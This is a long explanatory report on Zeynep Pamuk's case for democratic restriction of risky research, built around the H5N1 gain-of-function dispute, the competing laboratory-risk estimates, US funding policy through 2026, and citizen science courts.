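# Zeynep Pamuk on Restricting Risky Research: The Gain-of-Function Case

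## The H5N1 experiments and the US funding pause

Zeynep Pamuk is Associate Professor of Contemporary Political Theory at Oxford, and Pamuk's research interests include the role of expertise in politics (University of Oxford, *Zeynep Pamuk*). In *Risk and Fear* and the book *Politics and Expertise*, both published in 2021, Pamuk asks whether a democracy may restrict dangerous research before anyone has established the harm, and whether the public's fear of the research is a good reason to do so. Both questions arise in a dispute over bird flu research that began in 2011 and that the US government has still not settled.

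The U.S. Government (2014) defined "gain of function" as any change to a biological agent that gives it a new or stronger activity, which includes a great deal of harmless laboratory work. The dispute has been about the small part of this research that makes a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. The rest of this report uses the term in that narrower sense.

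### Two experiments and a voluntary halt

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but about 60% of confirmed human cases have been fatal. In 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison revealed that their groups had each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers study ferrets in place of people because, as Buhnerkempe and Gostic explain, the animals develop many of the same symptoms. The results suggested, but did not prove, that H5N1 could cause a human pandemic.

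Fouchier's group had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group had submitted its paper to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The advice was not binding, but the journals delayed publication. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and heard further evidence on risks and benefits. It then supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

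Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu scientists announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind, which eventually lasted a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* (2014). The halt was a promise among colleagues and had no legal force, so a laboratory that had not joined could continue. It ended in January 2013. A month later, the US government released two documents with new policies for work on H5N1 and certain other pathogens, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* (2013).

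### The funding pause

The next restriction came on 17 October 2014, when the White House announced that federal agencies would stop providing new money for certain gain-of-function studies while it reviewed their risks and benefits. Steenhuysen (2017), in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*, traces the decision to safety breaches elsewhere, involving anthrax and avian flu at federal laboratories. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, gave the same reason in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014).

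The pause covered only projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. (The last two are coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease.) Scientists could still study natural strains unless the tests themselves seemed likely to enhance the virus. Surveillance and vaccine programmes continued. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, count about 18 NIH projects that the pause may have covered.

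The pause also had little binding force. The government could withhold its own money, and it asked everyone else, including researchers with existing grants, to stop voluntarily. A laboratory with private or foreign funding could legally continue. The pause had no fixed end date and would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that Francis Collins, then NIH director, later acknowledged that the agency had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function experiments during the pause.

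Pamuk criticises how the government reached this decision. The scientists disagreed among themselves about whether the danger justified any pause, and they used numbers to argue their case.

### Two estimates of the risk

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, supported the pause and wanted a proper risk assessment before it ended. To show that one was possible, they worked out an illustration from the accident record. Between 2004 and 2010, US laboratories handling the most tightly controlled pathogens reported four staff infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year is one laboratory-year). That makes about 0.2% per laboratory per year. From simple models of flu outbreaks Lipsitch and Inglesby took a chance of 5% to 60% that one infected worker would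 start an outbreak that escaped control. The chance of a laboratory starting a pandemic in a given year is then:

- at the low end, 0.2% × 5% = 0.01%, or one in 10,000
- at the high end, 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%, or roughly one in 800

The second half of the sum is the number of deaths. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's people, of whom there were then about 7 billion. For the share of infected people who would die, Lipsitch and Inglesby used anything from 1%, for a much weakened virus, to 60%, for one as lethal as H5N1 in the confirmed cases:

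- at the low end, 7 billion × 24% × 1% ≈ 17 million deaths
- at the high end, 7 billion × 38% × 60% ≈ 1.6 billion deaths

(Lipsitch and Inglesby's article has 2 million and 1.4 billion, but the 2 million looks like a slip, since their later results fit the 17 million.) They multiplied probability by deaths to get an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million lives for each laboratory-year. This is an average over a very large number of years, nearly all with no deaths and a few catastrophic. A different accident record, from NIH's infectious disease laboratories, had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work by one person. It led to a higher estimate of between 10,000 and over 10 million expected deaths for each year of one person's full-time work.

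In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier replied with an estimate based on conditions in the Rotterdam laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so Fouchier started from a rate of fewer than one infection in 70,000 person-years. Staff there handle the virus only inside sealed cabinets, wear protective equipment and work with animals in pairs, and Fouchier assumed that these measures together reduce the risk tenfold. Fouchier then cut the remaining risk by 65% to account for vaccination, and what was left by 80% for prompt antiviral treatment. This gives less than one infection in a million years for a laboratory with ten staff.

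Fouchier then lowered his estimate of the chance of spread. He reasoned that a vaccinated and treated worker would shed perhaps a hundredth as much virus, and that quarantine would reduce the worker's contacts from about a hundred to one or none. He also halved the estimate because the laboratory strains spread less well than pandemic flu.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of an infection in the laboratory | about 0.2% | below 0.0001% |
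| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | below 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance per year of both | 0.01% to 0.12% | less than 1 in 33 billion |
| Deaths in a resulting pandemic | 17 million to 1.6 billion | no number; considers such tolls unrealistic |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The chance of infection accounts for a factor of 2,000 and the chance of spread for another 20,000. The assumed death toll makes little difference by comparison. Multiplying the worst case of 1.6 billion deaths by Fouchier's highest probability gives an expected toll of about one death in twenty years of laboratory work.

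Most of the gap arises because Lipsitch and Inglesby asked how often laboratories of this general type have accidents, while Fouchier asked how often one unusually careful laboratory should have them, given how it is built and run. Fouchier's approach has some merit, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves listed better containment and staff vaccination among the reasons their numbers might be too high. They had also listed reasons their numbers might be too low, including the spread of such work to countries with looser standards.

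But Fouchier's number is far more precise than the evidence supports. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015) that a record with no infections does not show a rate of zero. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could be as high as three divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is about 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they started from, and the limit rises if only some of those laboratories worked with viruses. They add that workers have caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom, and that laboratories generally underreport infections.

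The tenfold reduction for equipment and training is an assumption, as Fouchier acknowledges. The multiplication also treats the safeguards as independent, though some would fail together. A worker who does not notice an exposure takes no antiviral drug and enters no quarantine, so one lapse removes both a factor of five and a factor of a hundred. If the resulting estimate of one escape in 33 billion years is wrong, the most likely reason is a mistaken step in the calculation, and the estimate does not account for that possibility.

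None of this proves the higher estimate. Fouchier could point to a decade of transmission studies without a recorded infection, and to natural flu pandemics about every 30 years. Still, a public body reading the exchange in early 2015 had two estimates from qualified people, one that made the work look indefensible and one that made its risk look negligible. Fouchier, who gave the lower estimate, openly declared that he does these experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked that people without a personal stake direct the official assessment.

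### What the experiments were worth

The debate was about benefits as well as risks. When it announced the pause, the U.S. Government (2014) credited gain-of-function studies with helping scientists judge which emerging pathogens could cause a pandemic, informing preparedness, and advancing countermeasures such as vaccines. Supporters can also point to the tools that US officials and the World Health Organization use to rank animal flu viruses by pandemic risk. Spread between ferrets is one of the measures in those tools, as Belser, Barclay and colleagues note in *Ferrets as Models for Influenza Virus Transmission Studies and Pandemic Risk Assessments*. Some also hold that the experiments settled whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals at all, which nothing else could have done.

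Lipsitch and Inglesby dispute how much this helped anyone. The genetic markers found in such experiments do not reliably carry over from one flu strain to another, so a surveillance officer who finds one in a wild virus cannot conclude much. Nobody has ever identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic, so there is no evidence that the markers improve prediction. Some governments were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before 2011, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no discernible effect of the experiments on preparations afterwards. Their most general objection is that the money would otherwise pay for other flu research or public health work, which might also bring unforeseen benefits, at much lower risk. On this view, supporters have to show what a dangerous experiment adds to that other work, not just that it has some value.

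The use of ferrets complicates both sides' case. Fouchier argues that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly among people, which lowers the risk. If so, the result is also less useful as a warning about how the virus might spread among people. Fouchier replies that animal models teach fundamentals, which scientists must then check before applying them to humans. That is a fair defence of the science, but it is more modest than the promise that the research will predict pandemics.

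### How the pause ended

NSABB led the formal review together with the National Academies, which held public meetings. NIH also commissioned a long assessment from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon largely compared modified strains with natural ones and did not try to settle the absolute probability that Fouchier and his critics had disputed. In May 2016 NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight.

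The pause ended on 19 December 2017 with NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The P3CO framework (for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight") replaced it with a system for reviewing proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens that were likely to be highly transmissible and virulent. According to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017), an independent panel of experts evaluated a proposal's science, safety, benefits and ethics before the Department of Health and Human Services considered it. Collins did not regard the new system as a significant shift. Critics of the research also saw little change, and were unhappy about it. Some who welcomed the framework told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, 2017) that it left open how scientists should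 publish their findings.

H5N1 has since spread naturally to dairy cattle, which US officials confirmed in March 2024, and opponents of restriction have said that the rules slowed research on the outbreak. The funding pause could hardly have caused this, since it had ended six years earlier and largely did not cover natural strains. Later rules are a more plausible cause, because review can delay a proposal and the prospect of review can deter a scientist from writing one. Studies that nobody proposed leave no record, so the amount of lost research is hard to measure, but a public body should not treat the lack of a figure as evidence that nothing was lost.

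### US policy since 2025

The Biden administration widened the rules in May 2024 to cover more experiments, though fewer than it had first proposed (Science, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). The new rules had little time to work before May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order suspended federal funding for what it termed "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. NIH's instructions, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, were to terminate such projects in countries of concern or in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend the rest at least until the new policy took effect. The order's deadlines passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that the delay was very disappointing.

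The policy finally came in July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described it as the first explicit prohibition of such research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding work that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include greater transmissibility, a changed range of hosts, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen. The ferret experiments would easily meet the condition about outcomes. If research only might lead to one of them, an agency may fund it after a single national review body, to be made up of officials and subject experts, has advised that it falls outside the prohibition.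 Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

This is broader than the 2014 pause, which named three kinds of virus, but like the pause it restricts only federal funding. An institution that takes federal life sciences funds must also report its privately funded work of this kind, but stopping that work everywhere would require legislation. For now, a working group is to look into the options.

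Applying the ban also requires judgment. Someone has to decide whether the consequences could be significant, and reviewers are instructed in a footnote to weigh them against possible medical benefits. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, expects the policy to impede the response to future outbreaks. The suspensions of 2025 lend that worry some support. They halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

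Those projects cannot resume until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. In September 2026 NIH still had all of them on hold, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. The policy sets the deadline for the guidance as 17 November 2026 in one section and 16 January 2027 in another. If the agencies take until the later date, the suspension will have lasted at least twenty months.

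## Deciding whether research may be restricted

A public body could not have known from the two accident estimates of 2015 whether the ferret experiments were safe enough. *Risk and Fear* discusses what such a body may do while it is uncertain. Pamuk argues that it may restrict research even when the harm would come only from later use, and that public fear can be a reason to do so.

The examples in the article's abstract are killer robots (weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision) and geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate). The pathogen example comes from a 2022 interview, Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, in which Pamuk cited the funding pause as the kind of decision society should not leave purely to scientists. Applying the article's argument to H5N1 is therefore partly a reconstruction.

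### The slippery slope

Calls to halt research on a new technology usually rest on an argument that Pamuk sets out like this:

1. Research on the technology will lead to its deployment.
2. There are decisive moral reasons against deploying it.
3. So nobody should do the research.

This argument requires the reasons against deployment to be decisive. In *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, the philosopher Daniel Callies (2019) compares it with a weaker argument in which those reasons are only serious. The weaker argument fails because people often have serious reasons both for and against the same action. With decisive reasons the conclusion follows, but the premises are harder to establish. Callies doubts both premises for stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

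Callies disputes the first premise by pointing out that only about one in nine pharmaceutical compounds gets from research to development, and that South Africa built a nuclear bomb and then dismantled it. The drug figure is weak evidence. Companies test many compounds because they expect most to fail, so a research programme can succeed even if most of its compounds do not. South Africa is a better example because it shows that a state can give up a weapon even after building it, but one case is little evidence of how often other states would.

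On the second premise, Callies agrees that deploying aerosols now would be wrong. Whether it would always be wrong depends on effects that nobody yet knows, and more research may be the only way to discover them. Opponents therefore want to stop research that could supply the evidence they need. But supporters cannot use the same ignorance to show that deployment would be safe.

Andow (2023) argues in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments* that opponents of geoengineering research need not claim that deployment is inevitable. Their real worry is "institutional momentum". A research programme creates sunk costs, institutions whose mission is to promote the project, and scientists who lobby for the work to continue. Under that pressure, decision-makers may give too little thought to whether deployment is right. If the threat is credible and the result could be catastrophic, a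 precautionary principle lets a government act before anyone has established how likely the catastrophe is.

On Andow's version, a public body has to look at how the institutions around the research behave, which it can do without waiting for the science. Callies replies that momentum could be controlled by a regulator that approves each stage separately, a "red team" of researchers who look for faults, and official representation for the public. But Callies also observed in 2019 that no regulator was overseeing geoengineering research, and Andow's worry stands until such institutions exist.

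Stopping research as a precaution can also be dangerous. *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (Legal Planet, 2021) argues that the longer opponents stall the work, the more they increase the risk of the harms they fear. With H5N1, a halt that prevents a laboratory accident might also weaken defences against a natural pandemic. If any credible threat justifies action, the precautionary principle supports both stopping the research and funding it. The public body still has to compare the two threats, which it could not do in the first place.

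### Acting while the question is open

Pamuk accepts that scientific uncertainty makes the slippery-slope argument hard to prove or disprove. She asks instead whether and when a restriction is permissible while the uncertainty lasts. Permission to restrict research is easier to defend than a duty to restrict it, since a democracy remains free to let the research continue. Pamuk declined to tell Undark which areas should be off-limits because she thinks that is a collective decision.

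Pamuk considers two kinds of uncertainty. Empirical uncertainty is not knowing what will happen or how likely it is, such as how often a virus will escape from a laboratory. Normative uncertainty is not knowing, or not agreeing, how good or bad an outcome would be. People who agree on every accident statistic can still disagree about whether a modest gain in knowledge is worth a tiny chance of millions of deaths, and better data will not settle that disagreement.

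In practice the two are hard to separate. Pamuk told Kempf (2021), in *Zeynep Pamuk on the Role of Science and Expertise in a Democracy*, that scientists constantly have to judge whether evidence is sufficient or an approximation good enough, partly by considering what would follow if they were wrong. In the 1980s AIDS activists challenged such judgments because patients would bear the consequences. In the ferret dispute, too, whether to treat a record without infections as a sign of negligible risk depends partly on which mistake one would rather make. A public body therefore cannot expect experts to give it a risk estimate free of value judgments.

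### From research subjects to the public

Pamuk starts from the ethical rules for research on people, which require informed consent and a reasonable balance of risk and benefit. In the abstract, she says that these rules need modifying but does not explain how, so the details here are a reconstruction. The appeal of starting from these rules is fairly clear, since an ethics board can reject a drug trial without proof that the drug would hurt anyone, and hardly anyone regards this as an attack on science.

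Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, make a similar argument about pathogens. Under the Nuremberg Code, a founding document of research ethics, the risk to participants must not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. Lipsitch and Galvani think this principle applies with even more force when research puts the wider public at risk. But according to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026), US rules set no specific limit on the risk to bystanders and do not require their consent, even when researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It is hard to see why volunteers should have more protection than bystanders who never consented.

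Individual consent cannot work for a whole public. A laboratory cannot ask everyone whom a pandemic might reach, and even if it could, a single refusal would block any study. The decision therefore has to be collective, and some people will have to live with a choice they opposed. This is a real loss, because they cannot opt out of a pandemic the way they could stay out of a drug trial they distrusted.

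Another option is to make the risk so small that consent is no longer needed. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* (2020) describes how strict biosafety and isolation of the volunteers could bring the risk to third parties near zero. Fouchier would say that the Rotterdam laboratory already meets this standard. His critics dispute this, so a laboratory would need outsiders to confirm its safety before relying on this option.

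The rules also have to cover more kinds of harm. Ethics boards look mainly at what a study might do to its participants. The main US regulations, known as the Common Rule, tell boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. But killer robots would cause harm when used, perhaps decades later and by people who had no part in the research.

### Harm from later use

Pamuk holds that a democracy may limit research to prevent such harm. The usual alternative is to allow the research and regulate how its results are used. Where that works, it is better, because society keeps the knowledge. A reconstruction of Pamuk's case should therefore focus on technologies that governments could not reliably control later. Later control can fail because nobody can withdraw a published method, and because a rival state may deploy what the first state only meant to study. Where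 later control is likely to succeed, staged approval of the kind Callies suggests would be enough.

Scientists sometimes answer that they only seek knowledge and that others are responsible for its use. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (2001), in *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, replies that researchers must justify this defence. It holds when practical consequences are remote, as they may be in string theory. When harmful uses ought to be obvious, a researcher who claims to be motivated purely by curiosity is at best deceiving himself. The defence would clearly fail for work on targeting systems for autonomous weapons.

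Killer robots are an easy case for Pamuk, who suggested to Undark that they might have no conceivable benefits. Military planners would disagree, if only because robots could keep soldiers out of danger. Matthew Cole (2023), reviewing *Politics and Expertise*, finds it odd that Pamuk argues for banning certain weapons without mentioning the military's influence on research agendas. That influence would strengthen Pamuk's case. An army that pays for weapons research usually wants weapons, so the research is much more likely to lead to deployment than the drug statistics suggest. Military influence would also make a ban harder to pass and enforce.

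### Fear as a reason

Pamuk also concludes, more controversially, that a democracy may restrict research preemptively on the grounds of public fear and anxiety, before there is enough evidence to establish the risk.

One way to reconstruct the reasoning is to start from a patient's right to refuse a trial, even because of a fear that the doctor considers groundless. If a collective decision replaces individual consent, the public's fears should have some weight too. Anxiety is also a harm in itself, and it begins as soon as people learn about the research.

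Pamuk gave two further reasons in a 2024 podcast by Borel and Rothschild, *Risky Science and Public Consent*. On large questions such as geoengineering or heritable gene editing, she considers values and emotions a proper part of how people decide what future they want. She also thinks that scientists who press ahead despite the public's fears make people trust science even less.

One objection is that frightened people judge risks badly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes an error he calls "probability neglect", in which people with a vivid disaster in mind think about how bad it would be and hardly at all about how likely it is. Alta Charo, a professor emeritus of law and bioethics who appeared with Pamuk on the podcast, has met people who feared that a bite from a genetically engineered mosquito would turn them into mosquitoes. The flu researchers Peter Palese and Taia Wang objected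 to the alarm over H5N1 on similar grounds, arguing that "fear needs to be put to rest with solid science and not speculation" (quoted in Virology Blog's *H5N1 facts not fear*, 2012).

Pamuk replied to Charo that public misunderstanding is a serious problem, but one that calls for better understanding and gives no reason to take the decision away from the public. Her reply shows why officials should not ignore a mistaken fear, but it does not show that the fear should stop useful research if explanation fails. Mosquitoes that cannot carry malaria might save many lives, and the interests of the people who would otherwise die also matter.

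A better approach would be to check whether people are still afraid once they have accurate information. If they aren't, their fear justified only a delay long enough to inform them. If they are, their fear probably reflects how much risk they are willing to bear, and a virologist has no special authority on that.

Probability neglect is also a weaker charge in the H5N1 case. People could hardly neglect the probability when expert estimates differed by a factor of 40 million. Palese did have reasons to think the danger was overstated. According to National Geographic's *Flu Fighters*, he argued that a virus can spread among ferrets without being able to spread among humans, and that the official H5N1 death rate of 60% counted only people who had gone to hospital and tested positive. But Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated 17 million deaths using a death rate of 1%, so there was reason to worry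 even if the official rate was far too high.

Charo's broader reason for doubting public feeling is that it follows the mood of the age. In her account, nineteenth-century Americans were so enthusiastic about railways and bridges that they worried too little about injured workers, while the wars of the twentieth century made people dwell on the destructive power of science. This is a fair warning, but it applies to public confidence as much as to public fear. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* credits fear of nuclear catastrophe with helping to build support for arms control, but this is a poor precedent for preemptive restriction because the world had already seen what nuclear weapons do.

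A company might also stir up fear about a competitor's research, or a politician might stir up fear to win votes. Restrictions based mainly on fear should therefore expire unless the public body renews them after hearing the evidence again.

### Freedom of inquiry

In the podcast, Pamuk said that there is "no unlimited right to freedom of inquiry" and that bans should be considered. Put that way, the claim is hard to dispute, since consent rules already limit what scientists may do. The disagreement is about how strong the reasons for a restriction have to be.

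Defenders of free inquiry often appeal to John Stuart Mill. Kitcher argues that Mill mainly wanted to protect people's freedom to work out and pursue their own idea of a good life, and that some research can damage this freedom. His example is research into supposed natural differences between races or sexes. He concludes that scientists should not do this research if the evidence will probably be inconclusive, a biased public will take it as proof of inferiority, and people who are already worse off will suffer as a result.

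Yet he opposes a ban, because many people would assume that the authorities were hiding an unpleasant truth, and the prejudice would grow. He doubts that withdrawing public funds would work any better.

This objection does not carry over well to pathogens. In Kitcher's example the harm comes from what people believe, so a ban that strengthens the belief makes the harm worse, whereas a virus infects people whatever they believe. A ban on pathogen research could still backfire by driving the work to countries with looser rules or making scientists less open about accidents. These are practical problems, and governments can reduce some of them by agreeing on common rules.

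Kitcher and Pamuk differ more deeply about what to do in cases of doubt. Kitcher would give free inquiry the benefit of the doubt and abandon research only when its social consequences are clearly harmful. Pamuk would allow restriction earlier. Kitcher's rule is sensible when a society can notice and correct its mistake, but much less attractive when the first clear evidence of harm might be an outbreak. This is a good reason to allow preemptive restriction of research that could do enormous and irreversible damage, but it does not apply to most of the research that people find alarming.

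A public body needs better reasons for a legal ban on research than for refusing a grant, because a scientist has a much stronger claim to be left alone than to be funded.

### A proposed ferret study

Suppose a university laboratory asks a US agency to fund an experiment that would adapt H5N1 from dairy cattle until it spreads through the air between ferrets. The aim is to show surveillance officers which mutations to look for. Nobody has shown that the laboratory is unsafe.

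The proposal would certainly get a special review. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) traces the structure of US policy to a 2013 framework, which set out what kind of research needs higher review, which principles it must satisfy, and who above the funding agency decides. The framework doesn't specify how reviewers should weigh an unknown risk, which is the question Pamuk's argument addresses.

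The reviewers would start with the possible harms. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, notes that such work can threaten biosafety, through accidents, and biosecurity, through deliberate misuse. An accident would happen during the research, so the reviewers can count it without accepting anything Pamuk says about later use. They only have to give bystanders the protection that research subjects already have. Callies's point that research need not lead to deployment does not help the applicants, because a virus can escape without anyone deploying it.

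Misuse is different because the harm might come years later, when someone follows the published method. Reviewers can count that risk against the study only if they may restrict research to prevent harm from the use of its results. They could instead fund the work and ask the laboratory to keep the details private. But in 2012 the advisory board first opposed full publication and then accepted it within months, which suggests that reviewers should not rely on such requests.

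The benefits look smaller than they did in 2011. The original experiments already showed that a few mutations can let H5N1 spread between ferrets, so the only benefit to count for a new study is what it adds about the cattle strain. The reviewers should also consider alternatives. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, argues that the US principle on alternatives doesn't account for how different experiments can promote the same values. Almost no proposal will have an alternative that answers exactly the same scientific question, but vaccine research or wider testing of dairy herds might qualify if an alternative only has to prepare the country equally well for an H5N1 pandemic.

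Now suppose most people oppose the study. The reviewers should find out why. If people think the laboratory plans to release the virus on farms, the agency should correct the mistake and ask again. If they have heard both accident estimates and still do not want to bear the risk, Pamuk's argument allows the agency to count their fear against the study, even though nobody has established the danger. Here the fear would probably not change the result, since the safer alternatives already make the study hard to justify. It would matter more if the experts thought the study only slightly worth doing.

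The agency may therefore refuse to fund the study, but it does not have to. If the cattle virus began to spread between people and the study could help in choosing a vaccine, the agency could reasonably fund the same proposal. If it refuses, it should set a review date and state what evidence would change its decision. The laboratory must be able to obtain that evidence without making the virus, for example from independent inspections, a full record of accidents or results from a harmless strain. Otherwise the applicants could never provide it, and the restriction would in effect be permanent.

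## Deciding who decides, and how

In the ferret example, officials and their reviewers made the decision. But if a restriction depends partly on how much risk people are willing to bear, someone has to find out how much that is, and Pamuk does not think scientists or officials can simply guess.

### Self-restraint by scientists

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences published a letter calling for a pause on experiments with recombinant DNA, which involve altering gene sequences in the laboratory. Researchers complied, although the work had not yet harmed anyone, and a conference at Asilomar in California later drew up principles for resuming it. Many still admire the meeting, but some critics, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, see it as a way for experts to limit public participation and avoid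 burdensome government oversight. The flu scientists' voluntary halt in 2012 had the same weakness, since the people who wanted to do the experiments decided when to stop and restart them.

Pamuk told Undark that trusting scientists to monitor themselves is not enough. One reason is self-interest. After the First World War, for example, the American Chemical Society lobbied against the Geneva protocol banning chemical weapons. But Pamuk's objection would hold even if every scientist were scrupulous. In *Politics and Expertise*, she writes that scientists are "neither qualified nor properly authorized" to act as political representatives. A virologist who runs an extremely careful laboratory may still have no authority to decide what risk of a pandemic other people must accept.

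### Representatives, ballots and conventions

At a minimum, Pamuk wants elected representatives to make these decisions. They can pass laws, and voters can remove them. But representatives often accept expert advice without questioning it.

Her example is the swine flu scare of 1976, which she describes in *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* (2022). After a small outbreak at an army base killed one soldier, the director of the Center for Disease Control telephoned the members of an advisory committee to make sure they would not oppose mass vaccination. President Ford quickly accepted the plan, and Congress approved about $135 million with very little information about the science. The programme vaccinated 40 million Americans, but the pandemic never came, and the vaccine was later associated with a higher risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Some scientists at the agency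 had doubts, but the president and Congress did not look into them.

Pamuk's simplest remedy is for advisory committees to publish minority opinions, as Levie explains in *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise*. The US biosecurity board came close to this in 2012, when it split twelve to six over Fouchier's paper.

Ballot measures would take the decision away from representatives. Pamuk told Borel and Rothschild that she doesn't much like them, because voters often don't know what the issue is when they arrive to vote. She prefers procedures in which citizens listen to experts, deliberate and then vote. For research with planetary consequences, she suggests a national convention of perhaps hundreds of randomly selected people. The government would call them up like jurors, pay them and possibly make attendance compulsory.

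Such bodies have mostly dealt with smaller matters, such as the right age for cancer screening. Pamuk thinks they could handle larger ones, because even research that might affect the whole planet needs funding or permission from someone in particular. That is a fair answer about feasibility, but a US convention on flu research would leave out most of the people a pandemic could kill, as Congress does now.

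Politicians can also ignore a convention. France never adopted many of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate, and President Macron broke a promise to put all of them before the legislature. Pamuk told Levie that the convention still had a lot of impact and was more radical than people had expected, but she accepts that governments need to make firmer commitments to such bodies.

### The science court

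The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the original science court in the 1960s. Rival experts would cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists, who would rule on the facts and leave questions of value for later. In 1976 Minnesota tried to use one to settle a dispute over a power line across farmland, but the farmers rejected it as a ploy to give power to unelected experts. The name also hurt its reception. Allan Mazur, who worked on the project, recalls in *The Science Court* that it reminded people of Galileo's time, when authorities could dictate that the sun went round the earth.

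Pamuk keeps the adversarial hearing but replaces the scientist-judges with a citizen jury. Her court would also consider facts and values together, as she explained in The Page 99 Test (2022).

Citizens would set the agenda by collecting signatures. They might ask whether federal agencies should fund experiments that make H5N1 spread between mammals. Citizens would choose the question so that experts can't frame the debate. But people can only petition about research they have heard of, and Fouchier and Kawaoka revealed their work after doing it. A court meant to prevent harm would therefore need funders to publish risky proposals well before the experiments begin.

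The two sides would then recruit their experts. Stern (2022) explains in *Judging the Science* that the petitioners would argue one side, with some public money and probably help from interest groups, while the court's own staff would argue the other. In this case the petitioners might call Lipsitch and the staff might call Fouchier. This ensures that somebody opposes every petition, but public employees must sometimes argue against one they agree with.

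At the hearing, the experts would present their cases and take questions from each other and from the jurors. The court would probably be most useful at this stage. Someone could ask Fouchier what evidence he had that protective measures cut the risk tenfold, and ask Lipsitch why the accident record of other laboratories should apply to Rotterdam. The two men challenged each other in print, but few people outside the field would have read the exchange. Cross-examination would have shown the jurors that nobody knew the true accident rate.

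The jurors would then deliberate among themselves, so that they would not have to out-argue specialists, and choose one of the positions offered. Those positions limit what the jury can recommend. The policy that replaced the funding pause in 2017 was to fund some of the experiments after a special review. A jury asked only whether or not to fund the experiments could not have recommended that policy. A simple solution is to offer more than two options, and Stern's example of a question for the court has three.

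Pamuk told Undark that better scientific literacy would be critical to the court's success, though jurors would not need a PhD. She also cites research showing that juries and other citizen bodies have coped well with complex decisions. That is encouraging, but few trials require jurors to choose between risk estimates as far apart as one in 800 and one in 33 billion.

The verdict would go to policymakers as advice. Pamuk told Kempf that she is reluctant to make it binding, because the jurors are unelected and most citizens have no part in the process. She would require policymakers to consider the verdict and to hold another court if they reject it. No verdict would be final, since dramatic new evidence could justify a new hearing.

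### From advice to a ban

Pamuk has worked on both research bans and the idea of a science court for about a decade. Her CV (2024) lists a 2015 talk on whether a democracy can limit scientific inquiry and a 2017 talk proposing a science court with a citizen jury, and *Politics and Expertise* covers both subjects. Yet in 2024 she told Borel and Rothschild that she had not combined the two, though she saw no reason not to.

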